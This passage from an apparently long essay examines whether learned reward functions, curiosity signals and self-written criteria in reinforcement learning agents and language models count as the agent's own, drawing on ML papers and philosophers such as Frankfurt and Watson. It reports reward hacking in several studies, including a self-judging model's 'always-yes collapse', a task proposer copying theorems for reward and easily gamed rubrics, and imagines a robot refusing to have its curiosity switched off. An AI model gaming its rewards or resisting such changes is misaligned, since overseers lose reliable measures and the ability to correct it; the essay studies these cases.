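It is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. *Expected prediction error*, U, is the average discounted sum of these errors while the agent pursues a goal:

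U = 𝔼[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Each estimate after the first appears twice in this sum, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. What remains is

U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal from the starting state and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it. The derivation assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, during the attempt.

Suppose the robot reaches a certain corner on 80% of its attempts but estimates its chances at 30%. Ignoring discounting, V is 0.8 and V̂ is 0.3. On a successful attempt, the robot might raise its estimate to 0.5 halfway there, a surprise of 0.2, and then to 1 on arrival, a surprise of 0.5. These surprises total 0.7. On a failed attempt, they total −0.3. The average over all attempts is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5, which equals V − V̂.

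| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable and underestimated | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The same goal after learning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Impossible and correctly valued | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overestimated | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The agent loses interest in a goal once it knows the goal's value, and it never becomes interested in a goal it correctly regards as impossible. Gershman also considers a weighted mixture of value and expected prediction error. An agent using this mixture still prefers more valuable goals when nothing surprises it any more.

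Some evidence about people fits this. Gershman describes an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for a higher one. Most took the easy one when an adult told them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult invited them to make a game of it. The result of jumping is less predictable, so it offers more chance of a good surprise. But jumping also offers more chance to improve, so learning progress could explain this choice too.

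The two measures differ when an agent gets worse at something. If the robot's success at a goal drops from 80% to 50%, Gaven and colleagues' absolute measure of learning progress eventually scores the goal at 0.3, and the robot goes back to practise. Expected prediction error is −0.3 until the estimate catches up and 0 afterwards, so it never sends the robot back. Gershman sees an advantage in signed errors, because an agent that seeks out errors of either sign may spend a lot of time in unpleasant states. But it seems that an agent using signed errors may neglect skills it is losing.

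A bigger difficulty is that the agent does not know V. If it did, it could correct its estimate and the error would disappear. It must predict which goals will surprise it, presumably from how often similar goals have surprised it before. V also depends on the agent's current policy. If the robot never reaches a goal at present but could learn to, the goal's true value under that policy is 0, the same as an impossible goal's. The robot can tell the two apart only if it can foresee its own improvement. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

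### Why learned rewards are tied to an outside score

Gershman argues that methods that learn rewards, such as LIRPG, "do not learn truly subjective loss functions". These methods do learn what the agent optimises, but they normally tie it to an objective measure of task performance.

The outer loop adjusts the reward function to increase the task score, not the reward itself, because the easiest way to increase the reward would be to give the maximum in every state. Every action would then earn the same reward, so the policy learner would learn nothing.

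Something similar happens when language models grade their own work. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) turned each instruction into a checklist and rewarded a model for the share of items its answer satisfied. In one version, the model that wrote the answers also judged them, so it could earn more by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient judge. Without safeguards, the measured reward rose while the model's score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse". Their remedy includes training the judge on examples with known correct verdicts, so that the reward again depends partly on something outside the model.

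Rewarding agreement instead of approval has a similar weakness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses training in which a model answers a question several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. It proves that this training drives the model towards always giving the answer that was most probable at the start. If a model answers "12" in 60% of attempts and "15" in 40%, it will end up always answering "12", whether or not 12 is correct. Such training can still help a model that is usually right. According to an analysis cited in *Survive or Collapse* (2026), these rewards succeed when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fail when it doesn't.

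Safeguards other than a tie to task performance are possible. Expected prediction error has no such tie, but an agent that treats every state as rewarding will soon expect those rewards, and its prediction errors will fall to zero. Gershman adds that an agent could not gain by learning slowly to keep its errors large, because it would then obtain less value. This second protection seems weaker, because an agent that improved its policy but kept its estimates too low would be pleasantly surprised forever. The safeguard also assumes that the agent can't rewrite the formula.

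### Dependence on the agent and authorship by the agent

"Truly subjective" could mean that a criterion depends on the agent or that the agent produced it. The learned reward of Zheng and colleagues is subjective in the first sense because it depends on the agent's history, even though it is tied to the task score.

Expected prediction error depends more on the agent than the reward network's output does. Two robots with identical histories but different learning rates would have different estimates of that error and so rank goals differently, while the reward network would give both the same rewards. But the network could presumably take the agent's estimates as a further input, and it would still be tied to the task score.

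Neither criterion is the agent's own work:

| Criterion | Does it depend on the agent? | Where did it come from? |
|---|---|---|
| One point for reaching the goal | No | The designer |
| Expected prediction error | Yes, on its estimates | A theorist |
| Learned reward in Empty Rooms | Yes, on its history | An outer loop that maximised task score |

An agent that uses Gershman's function chooses its own goals, but Gershman decided that it should choose surprising ones. The calculation is about the agent, but the agent didn't design it. When an outer loop finds the rule instead, the designer is, if anything, less its author, because nobody wrote it.

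Gershman could reply that the tie itself is the problem, because an outer loop keeps a learned reward only if it raises an outside score. But Gershman's explanation of why animals don't live in permanent bliss relies on a similar tie. An animal that enjoyed being eaten or falling off cliffs would not survive for long, so natural selection keeps what animals find rewarding roughly in line with fitness, which is also an outside measure. If such shaping stopped a criterion from being truly subjective, few human criteria would be subjective. A more defensible objection, which seems right, is that meta-learning alone does not make a criterion subjective. Whether the tie still matters once training is over is a separate question.

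### Subgoals learned by meta-gradient

An outer loop can learn goals as well as rewards for experiences. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) does this with *options*, behaviours that last several steps, such as walking to a doorway. The agent has a manager that chooses between options and single moves. Each option has its own policy, a reward network that trains the policy, and another network that determines when the option ends. The reward and the ending together define a subgoal.

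In the inner loop, the manager learns to earn more task reward, while each option's policy learns to earn more of that option's reward. The outer loop then evaluates the updated agent on new experience, often from a different task, and uses meta-gradients to adjust each option's reward and when it ends so that the agent earns more task reward. Only the manager receives the goal of the current task, which discourages options that are useful for just one task.

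Veeriah and colleagues first tested this in a grid of four connected rooms, with all the training goals in three of them. The agent had four options. After training, three of the options led to the three rooms with goals, and the fourth largely duplicated two of the others. Nobody had told the agent that rooms would make good subgoals. The researchers then froze the options and gave them to untrained managers with new goal locations. These managers learned faster than both an agent limited to single moves and managers using options from two earlier methods. Options controlled more than 85% of the agent's behaviour.

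The method also worked in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes seen from the agent's point of view. Options learned in small mazes helped new managers learn faster in harder mazes on all four types of task and reach better final performance on three. The managers relied on options to explore but often used single moves for the last stretch to the goal.

Here the outer loop produces the available subgoals and the signals of success, which researchers usually supply. But the manager still selects subgoals by task reward. It chooses the north-west room only because going there increases that reward. Colas and colleagues do not count comparable subgoal-discovery methods as autotelic because the higher-level goals come from outside the agent.

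Gershman draws a related distinction between choosing an option and choosing a new reward function. Deciding which patch of trees to pick fruit from doesn't change a person's values, whereas having a child can radically change what they find rewarding. The options of Veeriah and colleagues are a partial exception, since each has its own reward. Choosing one changes the reward that part of the agent learns from, but the manager's reward stays the same.

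The task reward also determines which subgoals count as good. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, write that it is still unclear in general what makes a good way of dividing up behaviour, and that a division poorly matched to the task can slow learning. Veeriah and colleagues leave most of this choice to the outer loop, but they also penalise the manager slightly whenever an option ends, to encourage longer options. In the grid, a penalty of 0.05 gave the best results.

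### Learning how to choose

MAGELLAN, the language-model agent from Little-Zoo, instead learns to estimate its own competence at each goal. This matters because 80% of Little-Zoo's goals are impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water for the plants its prey would eat. Only about one goal in a thousand involves growing a carnivore. During training, the estimator learned to group impossible goals together, so a failure at one could lower its predictions for similar goals.

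With 25,000 goals, MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in every category of achievable goal. An agent given goals that the researchers had already sorted into groups learned even faster, partly because it could dismiss all the impossible goals at once. So the estimator made up for much of the missing expert knowledge, although the researchers still supplied the rule for using its estimates.

More recent systems learn to choose goals. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, started with mathematics problems that a small language model had failed on all 128 attempts. They made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes practice problems with answers, and the student trains on a batch of them for ten steps. The researchers then test the student on a sample of the hard problems, and the teacher's reward is the improvement in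 the student's accuracy. If the student goes from solving 2 of 64 problems to solving 4, the reward is about 0.03. The teacher learns from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, so no gradient has to pass through the student's training.

The teacher learned to write useful stepping stones towards the hard problems without ever seeing them. Training on its problems quadrupled first-attempt success on unseen hard problems in one collection and doubled it in another, while training directly on the hard problems gave only marginal gains. The teacher's problems helped even though most of its answers were wrong. Sundaram and colleagues also found that this reward worked better than rewards based on internal signals, such as how learnable a problem seems, which tended to make training unstable or the problems less varied.

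This system comes closest of these to having a learned selection criterion. The teacher's preferences among practice problems came from an outer loop, and nobody wrote down which problems make good practice. But those preferences exist only as tendencies in what the teacher writes, so they can't be examined as a separate function the way a learned reward can. If the teacher and student count as a single agent, that agent learned to set its own exercises for a purpose the researchers chose.

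*CompassPlay* (2026) shows that the source of the standard for good exercises matters. In a common set-up, a *proposer* writes tasks for a *solver* and earns more for harder ones, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. A task solved on one attempt in four earns a reward of 0.75, whether or not it teaches anything useful. CompassPlay instead rewards a task if learning from it would change the solver's parameters in roughly the same direction as learning from a reference set. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference set, this beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics.

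In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the reference was the solver's own proof of a theorem that the proposer could see. The proposer learned to earn reward by copying that theorem, often changing only the names. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible proposals were near copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The difficulty reward also depends on the solver but led to hardly any copying, so a standard drawn from the system's own state need not collapse in this way. In both cases, a proof-checking program outside the two models checked whether the proofs were correct.

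Other researchers let a language model choose its tasks without training it to choose well. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) adds a task-generating step to an existing agent, and notes that the agent's implementation or instructions always constrain its immediate goals, even when the instruction is as vague as maximising its long-term creative impact. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studies Eko, an agent with no such step and no instructions to generate tasks, experiment or play. The researchers observe whether it does so anyway in a world created after the model was trained. The prompt therefore can't explain any interests Eko shows, but the model's training still could. Eko has no formula or separate reward function to inspect, so researchers have to infer its criterion for choosing tasks from its behaviour.

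## Where the learned reward sits and who can change it

Whether a learned reward belongs to an agent depends on which part of the system counts as the agent. Researchers use the word "agent" for different parts, so one paper can place the reward inside the agent while another places it outside, even if the two systems are similar.

### Inside or outside the agent

Singh and colleagues place the source of reward outside the learning agent. In an animal, the brain computes reward through a process they call the critic, but they count the critic as part of the agent's "internal environment". The agent makes decisions and learns a *value function*, its estimates of how much reward will follow from each situation. If a cat comes running at the sound of a tin opener, the value it has learned to place on that sound is in the agent. The cat's taste for food and its curiosity are hard-wired from the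 start of life and are outside the agent. A reward rule from an outer loop would also be outside, however well it suited the agent.

In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek had earlier grouped the learning agent and its internal environment together as the "organism". Every reward signal arises inside the organism, so they write that "all reward is intrinsic" in this model. If so, curiosity cannot be distinguished from other motives by where its reward arises. They therefore redefined a reward function as extrinsic if it serves one particular problem and intrinsic if it helps with a wide class of problems. By that definition, a LIRPG reward trained on a single Atari game would be extrinsic and FAST would be intrinsic. The learned reward in Empty Rooms would fall between the two, because it works for any goal location but only in one kind of building.

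Knowing where a reward is located does little to settle whether it is the agent's own. For example, a simulated agent in a playroom earns intrinsic reward when a change in light or sound surprises it. The surprise depends on the agent's own predictions, but the researchers decided beforehand that light and sound mattered.

In the LIRPG paper, Zheng and colleagues draw the policy and the reward function as two modules inside one agent. This agent contains a criterion (the reward function), a policy that follows it, and a procedure for revising it.

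Alet and colleagues also treat the curiosity module and the policy learner as a single unit, which they call the "aggregate agent". It has the same inputs and outputs as an ordinary agent, but within it only the curiosity module receives the task reward. The module has no access to the policy, so FAST has to train a network to imitate the policy. Elsewhere in the paper, "agent" means the policy learner alone, as when they describe the environment, the curiosity module and the agent as three interacting parts.

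When a robot learns with the finished FAST program, whether the reward is the agent's own depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is only the policy learner, the reward is part of its surroundings. If the agent also includes the program, it has its own standard of what is worth seeking. If it also includes the search that found the program, the agent designed its own curiosity, although hardly anyone would describe it that way.

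### Agency relative to a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that this difficulty is general. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal and take four conditions for it from earlier work in philosophy and biology. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. A *reference frame* is a set of choices that settles whether a system meets each condition. They claim that measuring agency requires one.

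In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick can treat it as an object or as an extension of the hand, depending on what they are doing. A learning system built from a neural network raises the same question about where the agent ends. The agent could be the whole network together with its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Moving this boundary changes important quantities, including which policy counts as best.

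Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. Some systems count as agents under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another.

An observer can describe any system with outputs as pursuing some goal. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. The observer therefore needs another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to pick out the meaningful goals.

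Whether an agent adapts also depends on the definition. A robot with a fixed policy might always turn left at one junction and right at another. It adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means responding differently to the same junction later.

The argument about goals is weaker for learned rewards than for thermostats, because it concerns what one can infer from behaviour, and in most of these systems a researcher can open the code, find the reward function and test it directly. The argument about boundaries still applies, because finding the function does not show whose it is. Abel and colleagues present their case as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work.

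### Whether the choice of boundary is arbitrary

A passenger walking forward through a train might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and neither is a matter of opinion once the frame of reference is specified. If ownership works the same way, "this criterion is the agent's own" is incomplete until we specify the agent, but after that it can be true or false.

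Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they mention that one could pick the frame that best predicts or explains what happens. This principle is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we treat some systems as agents because it is useful to do so. They leave open whether the principle is defensible.

Some learned rewards are fairly clearly separate from the policies they train. Zheng and colleagues point out that their reward network and policy learner can be seen together as one large recurrent policy, a special case of the RL² method they compare it with. That description is accurate, and it includes no separate criterion, only a system whose behaviour changes with experience. But it gives no reason to expect the reward network to remain useful if the policy learner is replaced by one with different controls or a different learning method. Treating the reward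 network and policy learner as two parts does give a reason to expect this, and the experiments found that the reward network remained useful after such replacements.

However, the same line works poorly for predicting what the robot will do next. In Random ABC, whether the robot is about to try object C depends on whether it has already tried A, and the reward network's memory holds most of that information. It is therefore better to treat the two parts as one agent when predicting the next few episodes. LIRPG's parts seem harder to separate for any purpose, because its reward function adjusts to the current policy after every update and scores particular actions.

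So some boundaries are better than others, but the best one depends on the question. Predictive power alone also seems unlikely to settle ownership. If a driver in a hire car follows every instruction from the satnav, the driver and the satnav together are the best unit for predicting the route. But if the hire company has set the satnav to avoid toll roads, that doesn't make avoiding tolls the driver's own preference. Whether the driver knew about the setting and could change it would matter more.

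### Access and control in four systems

The same questions apply to a learned reward, and the answers don't depend on where we draw the boundary. In this table, "life" means the training of an agent that uses the reward.

| System | When the rule stops changing | What still changes during life | What drives the changes | Can the policy learner inspect or alter the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRPG | Not while training continues | All the reward function's parameters | Task reward | No, but its actions supply the data for each revision |
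| Many-lifetimes reward (Empty Rooms) | At the end of outer training | The reward network's memory | In outer training, task reward over a lifetime; in life, the agent's history | No, but its actions and their results enter the memory |
| FAST | At the end of the program search | The weights of its one network | In the search, the number of cells visited; in life, errors in predicting the agent's actions | No, but its actions train the network |
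| DERL | At the end of the search for a formula | Nothing, in the basic version | In the search, success on validation tasks | No |

None of the policy learners has access to the reward rule. The method of Zhang and colleagues, the alternative to LIRPG, comes closer because part of its policy network learns to respond to whatever reward function it is given, but the policy still cannot reject the reward.

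In the first three systems, the policy learner influences its later rewards, but its training doesn't teach it to use that influence. In Empty Rooms, what the robot does in one episode affects what the reward network rewards in the next. But the policy learner maximises intrinsic reward only within the current episode, so it gets no credit for making later rewards larger. In LIRPG, each policy update holds the current reward function fixed, although the policy's behaviour will affect the next revision of that function. A person might break a habit in order to change what they enjoy, but neither policy learner has any incentive to do something similar.

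LIRPG is the only one of the four whose basic rule changes during the agent's life. If both modules count as part of the agent, then the agent revises its own criterion. Its control is limited, though, because the revisions always move in whatever direction seems likely to raise the task score, and nothing in the agent can change that goal.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a version of DERL in which the criterion changes several times during the agent's life. The search picks a new formula for each stage of training. A fresh policy then trains from the beginning with the same formulas in the same order, ten for the household tasks and three for the science tasks. The formulas switch on a fixed schedule, regardless of what this policy has learned. This raised success on familiar ScienceWorld tasks from 47.7% to 98.2%, so a criterion can closely suit an agent's stage of development without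 the agent helping to choose it.

Another experiment with DERL shows that the proposer, the model that writes the formulas, can correct a bad criterion. The experiment reversed one of the four signals used for mathematics problems, so that it penalised correct formatting. The proposer learned to give that signal a negative weight, which cancelled the reversal. Final accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 79.2% with the original signals. A policy trained on a formula with the wrong sign could only have learned to format its answers badly. However, the proposer can only combine the four signals.

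### Language models that grade themselves

In these four systems, the part that acts is separate from the part that holds the rule. A language model can do both jobs with the same weights. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model write four answers to each prompt and then score each out of five. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the model to write more answers like the better one. The updated model then wrote and scored the next batch.

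This model has access to its criterion because the scoring instructions are in its prompt. They award a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers wrote these instructions and the model can't change them, but training changes how it applies them. Its scoring improved over the rounds, even though after the first round it trained only on answers, not on judging. Its answers also improved, with its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test rising from 9.9% to 20.4% over three rounds.

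The training still relied partly on outside judgments. The model first learned to judge from 1,630 examples selected to agree with human rankings, and Claude 2, another company's model, compared answers during training to determine when each round should stop. The method brought no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that it mainly helps the model use what it already knows.

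*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give it. This reward needs no scoring instructions and no judge. It depends only on the model, so every update to the model changes it. But like a reward for matching the model's most common answer, it can never favour an answer over one the model already finds more likely, so it can't correct the model's preferences. If owning a criterion requires some control over it, complete control seems to be too much, because the criterion then gives the agent nothing independent to follow.

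### Language models that write their own lessons

A model can also control what it learns from while something else does the grading. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of the passage's implications. It then trains on the self-edit and answers questions without seeing the passage. Self-edits that lead to better answers become more likely. For visual puzzles, the self-edit instead specifies how to rotate, flip or resize the examples, and sets training details such as the learning rate.

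After this training, accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. On a small set of puzzles, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the model was trained to write them. The model's self-edits determined how it was trained, but the questions and correct answers came from existing datasets.

SEAL gives a model unusual control over its own weights. Whether a self-edit helps depends on the weights at that moment, but the model can't inspect them and writes the edit from the passage or puzzle alone. Zweiger and colleagues add that one could split the system into a teacher model that writes the edits and a student model that learns from them. The same method would then look like one model training another, which raises the boundary problem again. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle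 be any code that changes the system, but both that study and SEAL restrict self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

Zweiger and colleagues think that models which reward themselves are limited by how well they can currently judge, and that learning from external data is more promising. Yuan and colleagues hope that the models' judgment will improve along with their other abilities, although they expect the effect to level off. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) partly supports the first view. In its early experiments, a model trained on its own tasks seemed to improve on the training loop's own tests. Most of the gain disappeared when the same problems came with a neutrally worded request, because the model had mainly adapted to the format of the tests.

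Later runs in the same study went better. The models wrote their own tasks, but a code interpreter supplied the correct answers, and the models couldn't change what it returned. On a separate exam of 889 problems, the starting model solved none. Three copies, each trained only on tasks from its own line of models, solved 38, 31 and 34 after one round and 67, 83 and 59 after three.

### Language models that write the criteria

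No interpreter can supply the right answer for a clinical report or an essay, so some 2026 systems have a model write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), one model with 8 billion parameters learns to write both the answers and the rubrics. A smaller model, whose weights never change, uses the rubrics to score each answer between 0 and 1.

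A rubric's reward increases with the gap between its scores for a better answer and a worse one. No person labels which answer is better. In one of three methods, the newer answer counts as better, and the worse one comes from the same model 20 to 100 training steps earlier. If a rubric gives the new answer 0.8 and the old one 0.5, the difference of 0.3 counts towards its reward.

This assumes the model is improving. If training had made the answers worse, the same rule would have favoured rubrics that scored the worse answers higher. The other two methods offer some protection, for example by using an answer to a misread version of the question as the worse answer. The model didn't deteriorate in the 500 steps Li and colleagues tested. It averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1. But the experiment can't show that newer answers would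 stay better over a much longer run.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, test each rubric before using it for training. One model writes two answers: a deliberately useless one that meets as many of the criteria as it can, and an honest one written without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.2 higher, the system tries up to twice to repair the rubric. Nearly 99% of the original question-and-rubric pairs could be gamed this way. For example, the criterion "mentions the correct dose" might reward an answer that names the topic but gives no dose.

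In one version, a frozen copy of the original model writes the tasks and rubrics, attacks and repairs them, and judges the answers. The model in training is therefore judged by criteria that an earlier version of itself wrote, and it cannot rewrite them, whatever it learns. On medical tasks written by physicians, it scored 10.3 points higher than a model trained on generated tasks and rubrics that had not been attacked and repaired. Dai and colleagues used the physicians' tasks to check progress and not as training examples, though the system did get a general description of them.

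In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model can add, reword, split, reweight or delete rubrics during training as it finds weaknesses in the model being trained. The language model cannot change a set of "anchor" rubrics, which are meant to keep the trained model from drifting too far.

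## Ownership by endorsement

An agent that cannot change its reward rule might still own it. Most parents could not stop loving their children if they tried, but they still regard that love as their own. On endorsement accounts of ownership, a motive belongs to someone if they endorse it, whatever caused it.

Philosophers developed endorsement accounts to explain autonomy, or self-government, in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls them "coherentist" because they require a person's motive to fit with some other state of mind that represents the person's point of view. On the strict version, it doesn't matter how the person came to have that point of view or whether it is sensible. If that is right, an agent could own a reward rule that an outer loop produced to maximise task score, if the agent endorsed the rule.

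### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire, as when a smoker wishes the craving would go away. Frankfurt focuses mainly on *second-order volitions*, which are desires that a particular desire move one to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand them better. This is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because the doctor doesn't want to act on the craving.

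Frankfurt then compares three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it every time and loses. Because this addict wants to act on the desire to abstain instead, the craving is in a sense an outside force. The willing addict is delighted with the craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. This addict's will is not free, because they would act on the craving in any case, but by wanting to act on it they have made it their own. Frankfurt allows that this could be true even if somebody else caused the addiction on purpose, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a motive's history matters.

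The remaining addict is what Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, someone who has desires but neither considers nor cares which of them leads to action. This addict may reason very well about how to get the drug, and may even have a conflicting desire to abstain. Frankfurt also counts very young children and all non-human animals as wantons.

### Valuing something and merely wanting it

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, doubts that desires about desires can explain what makes a motive one's own, and relies instead on the distinction between wanting something and valuing it, or judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the principles and aims they would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good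 and defensible life. A free agent can act on those values.

Whether a want expresses someone's values depends on its source or its role in their life, not on its object. A person may want to eat because they are hungry, or because they think they need the nourishment. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in the marriage. Watson concludes that wanting something because of one's upbringing is not the same as valuing it. Likewise, a tendency instilled by rewards during training should not count as a value just because it is strong and persistent.

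However, people can value a drive they did not choose. Many would think it a loss if they never felt hungry again and got their nourishment from tasteless capsules, so they value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. Similarly, someone can value their curiosity without having had any say in how it arose.

### Policies that speak for the agent

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a similar role to plans. According to a review of his essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a *self-governing policy* is a general intention about how much weight to give certain considerations when deciding what to do. For example, someone might have a policy of giving no weight to their desire for revenge.

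Bratman thinks such policies represent the agent's standpoint because they help make someone the same person over time. If I plan to visit a friend next month, the plan refers to the person who will make the trip, much as a memory refers to the person who had the experience. A craving for coffee doesn't include such a link. On this view, the desires that a person's policies support are the best candidates for what the person really wants.

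The reviewer is not convinced that a policy can do all of this. A person can reason from "I desire revenge" or from "revenge is a justifying consideration", and a policy of ignoring the desire may rule out only the first. A robot with a policy of ignoring its curiosity bonus could have the same problem. If the bonus had already raised the robot's value estimates for unexplored rooms, the robot could follow the policy perfectly and still head for them.

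### What endorsing a reward rule would require

To endorse its own curiosity, a robot would need some way to represent the curiosity rule, or at least the rule's effects, such as a tendency to enter rooms it has not seen. A policy learner that receives only a reward of 0.3 can learn from that number, but it has no representation of the rule or its effects to evaluate.

The robot would also need a standard to judge the rule by. This is hard to provide, because a good enough planner might appear to endorse any reward. Suppose a robot predicts its own future behaviour and plans to see as many new rooms as possible. If someone offered to switch off its curiosity, it would refuse, because it would predict seeing fewer new rooms without it. Like the willing addict, it would act to keep its desire. Frankfurt does not restrict the grounds on which someone can form a second-order volition, so this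 robot might well have one.

But a robot rewarded for standing still would refuse a change for the same reason. A criterion nearly always passes a test that uses it as the standard. Watson's account seems better here because it requires a source of motivation independent of the desire in question, and these robots have only the reward.

The robot's judgment would also have to make some difference to what it does. Watson notes that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, that would be evidence that they did not hold it. Similarly, a robot that printed "I disapprove of this bonus" and went on pursuing the bonus exactly as before would not have rejected it. It might be enough for the robot to avoid situations that trigger the bonus, or to give the bonus less weight. The robot would not need to be able to rewrite the rule, since the unwilling addict's rejection of the craving counts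 even though the addict always gives in.

A hospital delivery robot, for example, might notice that its curiosity makes it deliver medicines late. It might judge that punctual deliveries matter more than exploring new corridors, and start ignoring the curiosity bonus while carrying something. It might also keep exploring at night because it judges that knowing the building is worthwhile. That robot would endorse its curiosity at some times and reject it at others. None of the agents that learn from LIRPG, FAST or the reward network in Empty Rooms can do either.

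### Why learning from a reward is not endorsing it

Training a policy to fit its reward does not show that the policy endorses that reward. Policy-gradient training only makes an action more probable when reward follows it, and includes no step that evaluates whether the reward is worth pursuing. Behaviour can match a motive perfectly without endorsement, as with Frankfurt's three addicts, who all take the drug although one endorses the desire for it, one rejects it and one does not care.

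Value estimates are no better as evidence, despite their name, because they only predict reward and so take the reward rule for granted.

An agent with two rewards can have a conflict between them, but it does not side with either. If one action earns a LIRPG agent 0.2 less task reward than another but 0.3 more weighted intrinsic reward, the first action comes out ahead by 0.1 in total. When a wanton's desires conflict, it likewise acts on the stronger one.

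The outer loop evaluates the reward rule, but that evaluation does not belong to the robot that uses the rule. In Empty Rooms, the outer loop finished before that robot's lifetime began, and the robot cannot disagree with the result. Similarly, suppose a doctor adjusts a patient's medication until the patient's employer reports better work. The doctor and the employer may both approve of the patient's new enthusiasm for the job without anyone asking whether the patient approves of it.

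LIRPG is a less clear case, because the composite agent revises its own reward function during its life. But it cannot evaluate the task score that guides those revisions, so it is still a wanton about its most basic criterion.

Language models come closer to ownership by endorsement, since they can put a criterion into words and criticise it. When a model attacks and repairs rubrics in the system by Dai and colleagues, it evaluates a criterion, and the result affects what another model learns. However, the researchers set the standard for passing, and in the version where a frozen copy does the evaluating, the model in training takes no part in the evaluation.

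### The regress objection

An engineer could add a network that judges the reward rule and adjusts its weight. But that network would need training too, which raises the same question about whether its standard is the agent's own. The question would arise again for any further network added to evaluate that one.

Endorsement accounts of human autonomy face two versions of this objection. Watson's version is about authority. Second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so they only add more competing desires to a conflict, and a person could be as indifferent to them as a wanton is to a craving. The other version is about origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that if oppression or manipulation has shaped someone's desires, it may have shaped their judgments about those desires just as much. Those judgments would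 then have to pass the same test, and so would any judgments about them.

Frankfurt's original reply is that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work can properly insist that there is no further question about whether they want to want this. Watson finds this arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider desires of a higher order. If commitment itself is special, then commitment, not the higher-order desires, explains ownership.

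According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction with one's motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. This reply is hard to apply to simple machines. An agent trained with FAST shows no resistance to its reward, but only because it has no means of resisting. Satisfaction presumably requires that the agent could also be dissatisfied.

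Watson answers that people usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, rather than which of their desires should win, so they have no need to appeal to higher and higher levels of desire. They can reject some of their values, but only on the basis of others, and someone who rejected all of them at once would have no point of view left. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson must give some reason to believe that we can evaluate ourselves correctly, or the regress only moves from desires to values. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin 2014) defends Watson's account against Sarah Buss's argument that endorsement theories face a vicious regress.

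Watson's answer deals fairly well with the problem of authority, because it explains how a value differs from just another desire. It is less helpful on the problem of origin, since a single course of training could produce a whole set of values. Bratman's reply may explain why a policy represents an agent's standpoint, but it has the same limitation, because an outer loop could presumably train policies too.

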